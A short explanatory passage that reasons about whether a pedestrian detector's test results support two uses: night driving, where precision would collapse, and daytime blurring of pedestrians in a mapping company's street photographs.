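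The detector is unfit for this use, partly because its precision would be far lower on the road than in the test. The night images contain an average of 1.7 pedestrians each. If real night driving has one pedestrian per 20 images and the same number of false boxes per image, precision falls from 13% to about 0.5%.

A mapping company wants to blur pedestrians in street photographs before publishing them. It photographs only by day and requires 97% recall, which the daytime interval supports. The matching rule suits this use because a box that encloses the whole pedestrian also hides the face. False boxes blur things like a patch of wall or a tree, so 1.5 of them per photograph do little harm.

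The company can use the detector if its cameras and streets resemble those in the test. It would be relying on the daytime test result, because the guarantee covers only day and night combined. It also needs a way for people to request blurring, since about 16,000 of every million pedestrians would remain visible. If it started taking photographs at night, that figure would rise to about 120,000.
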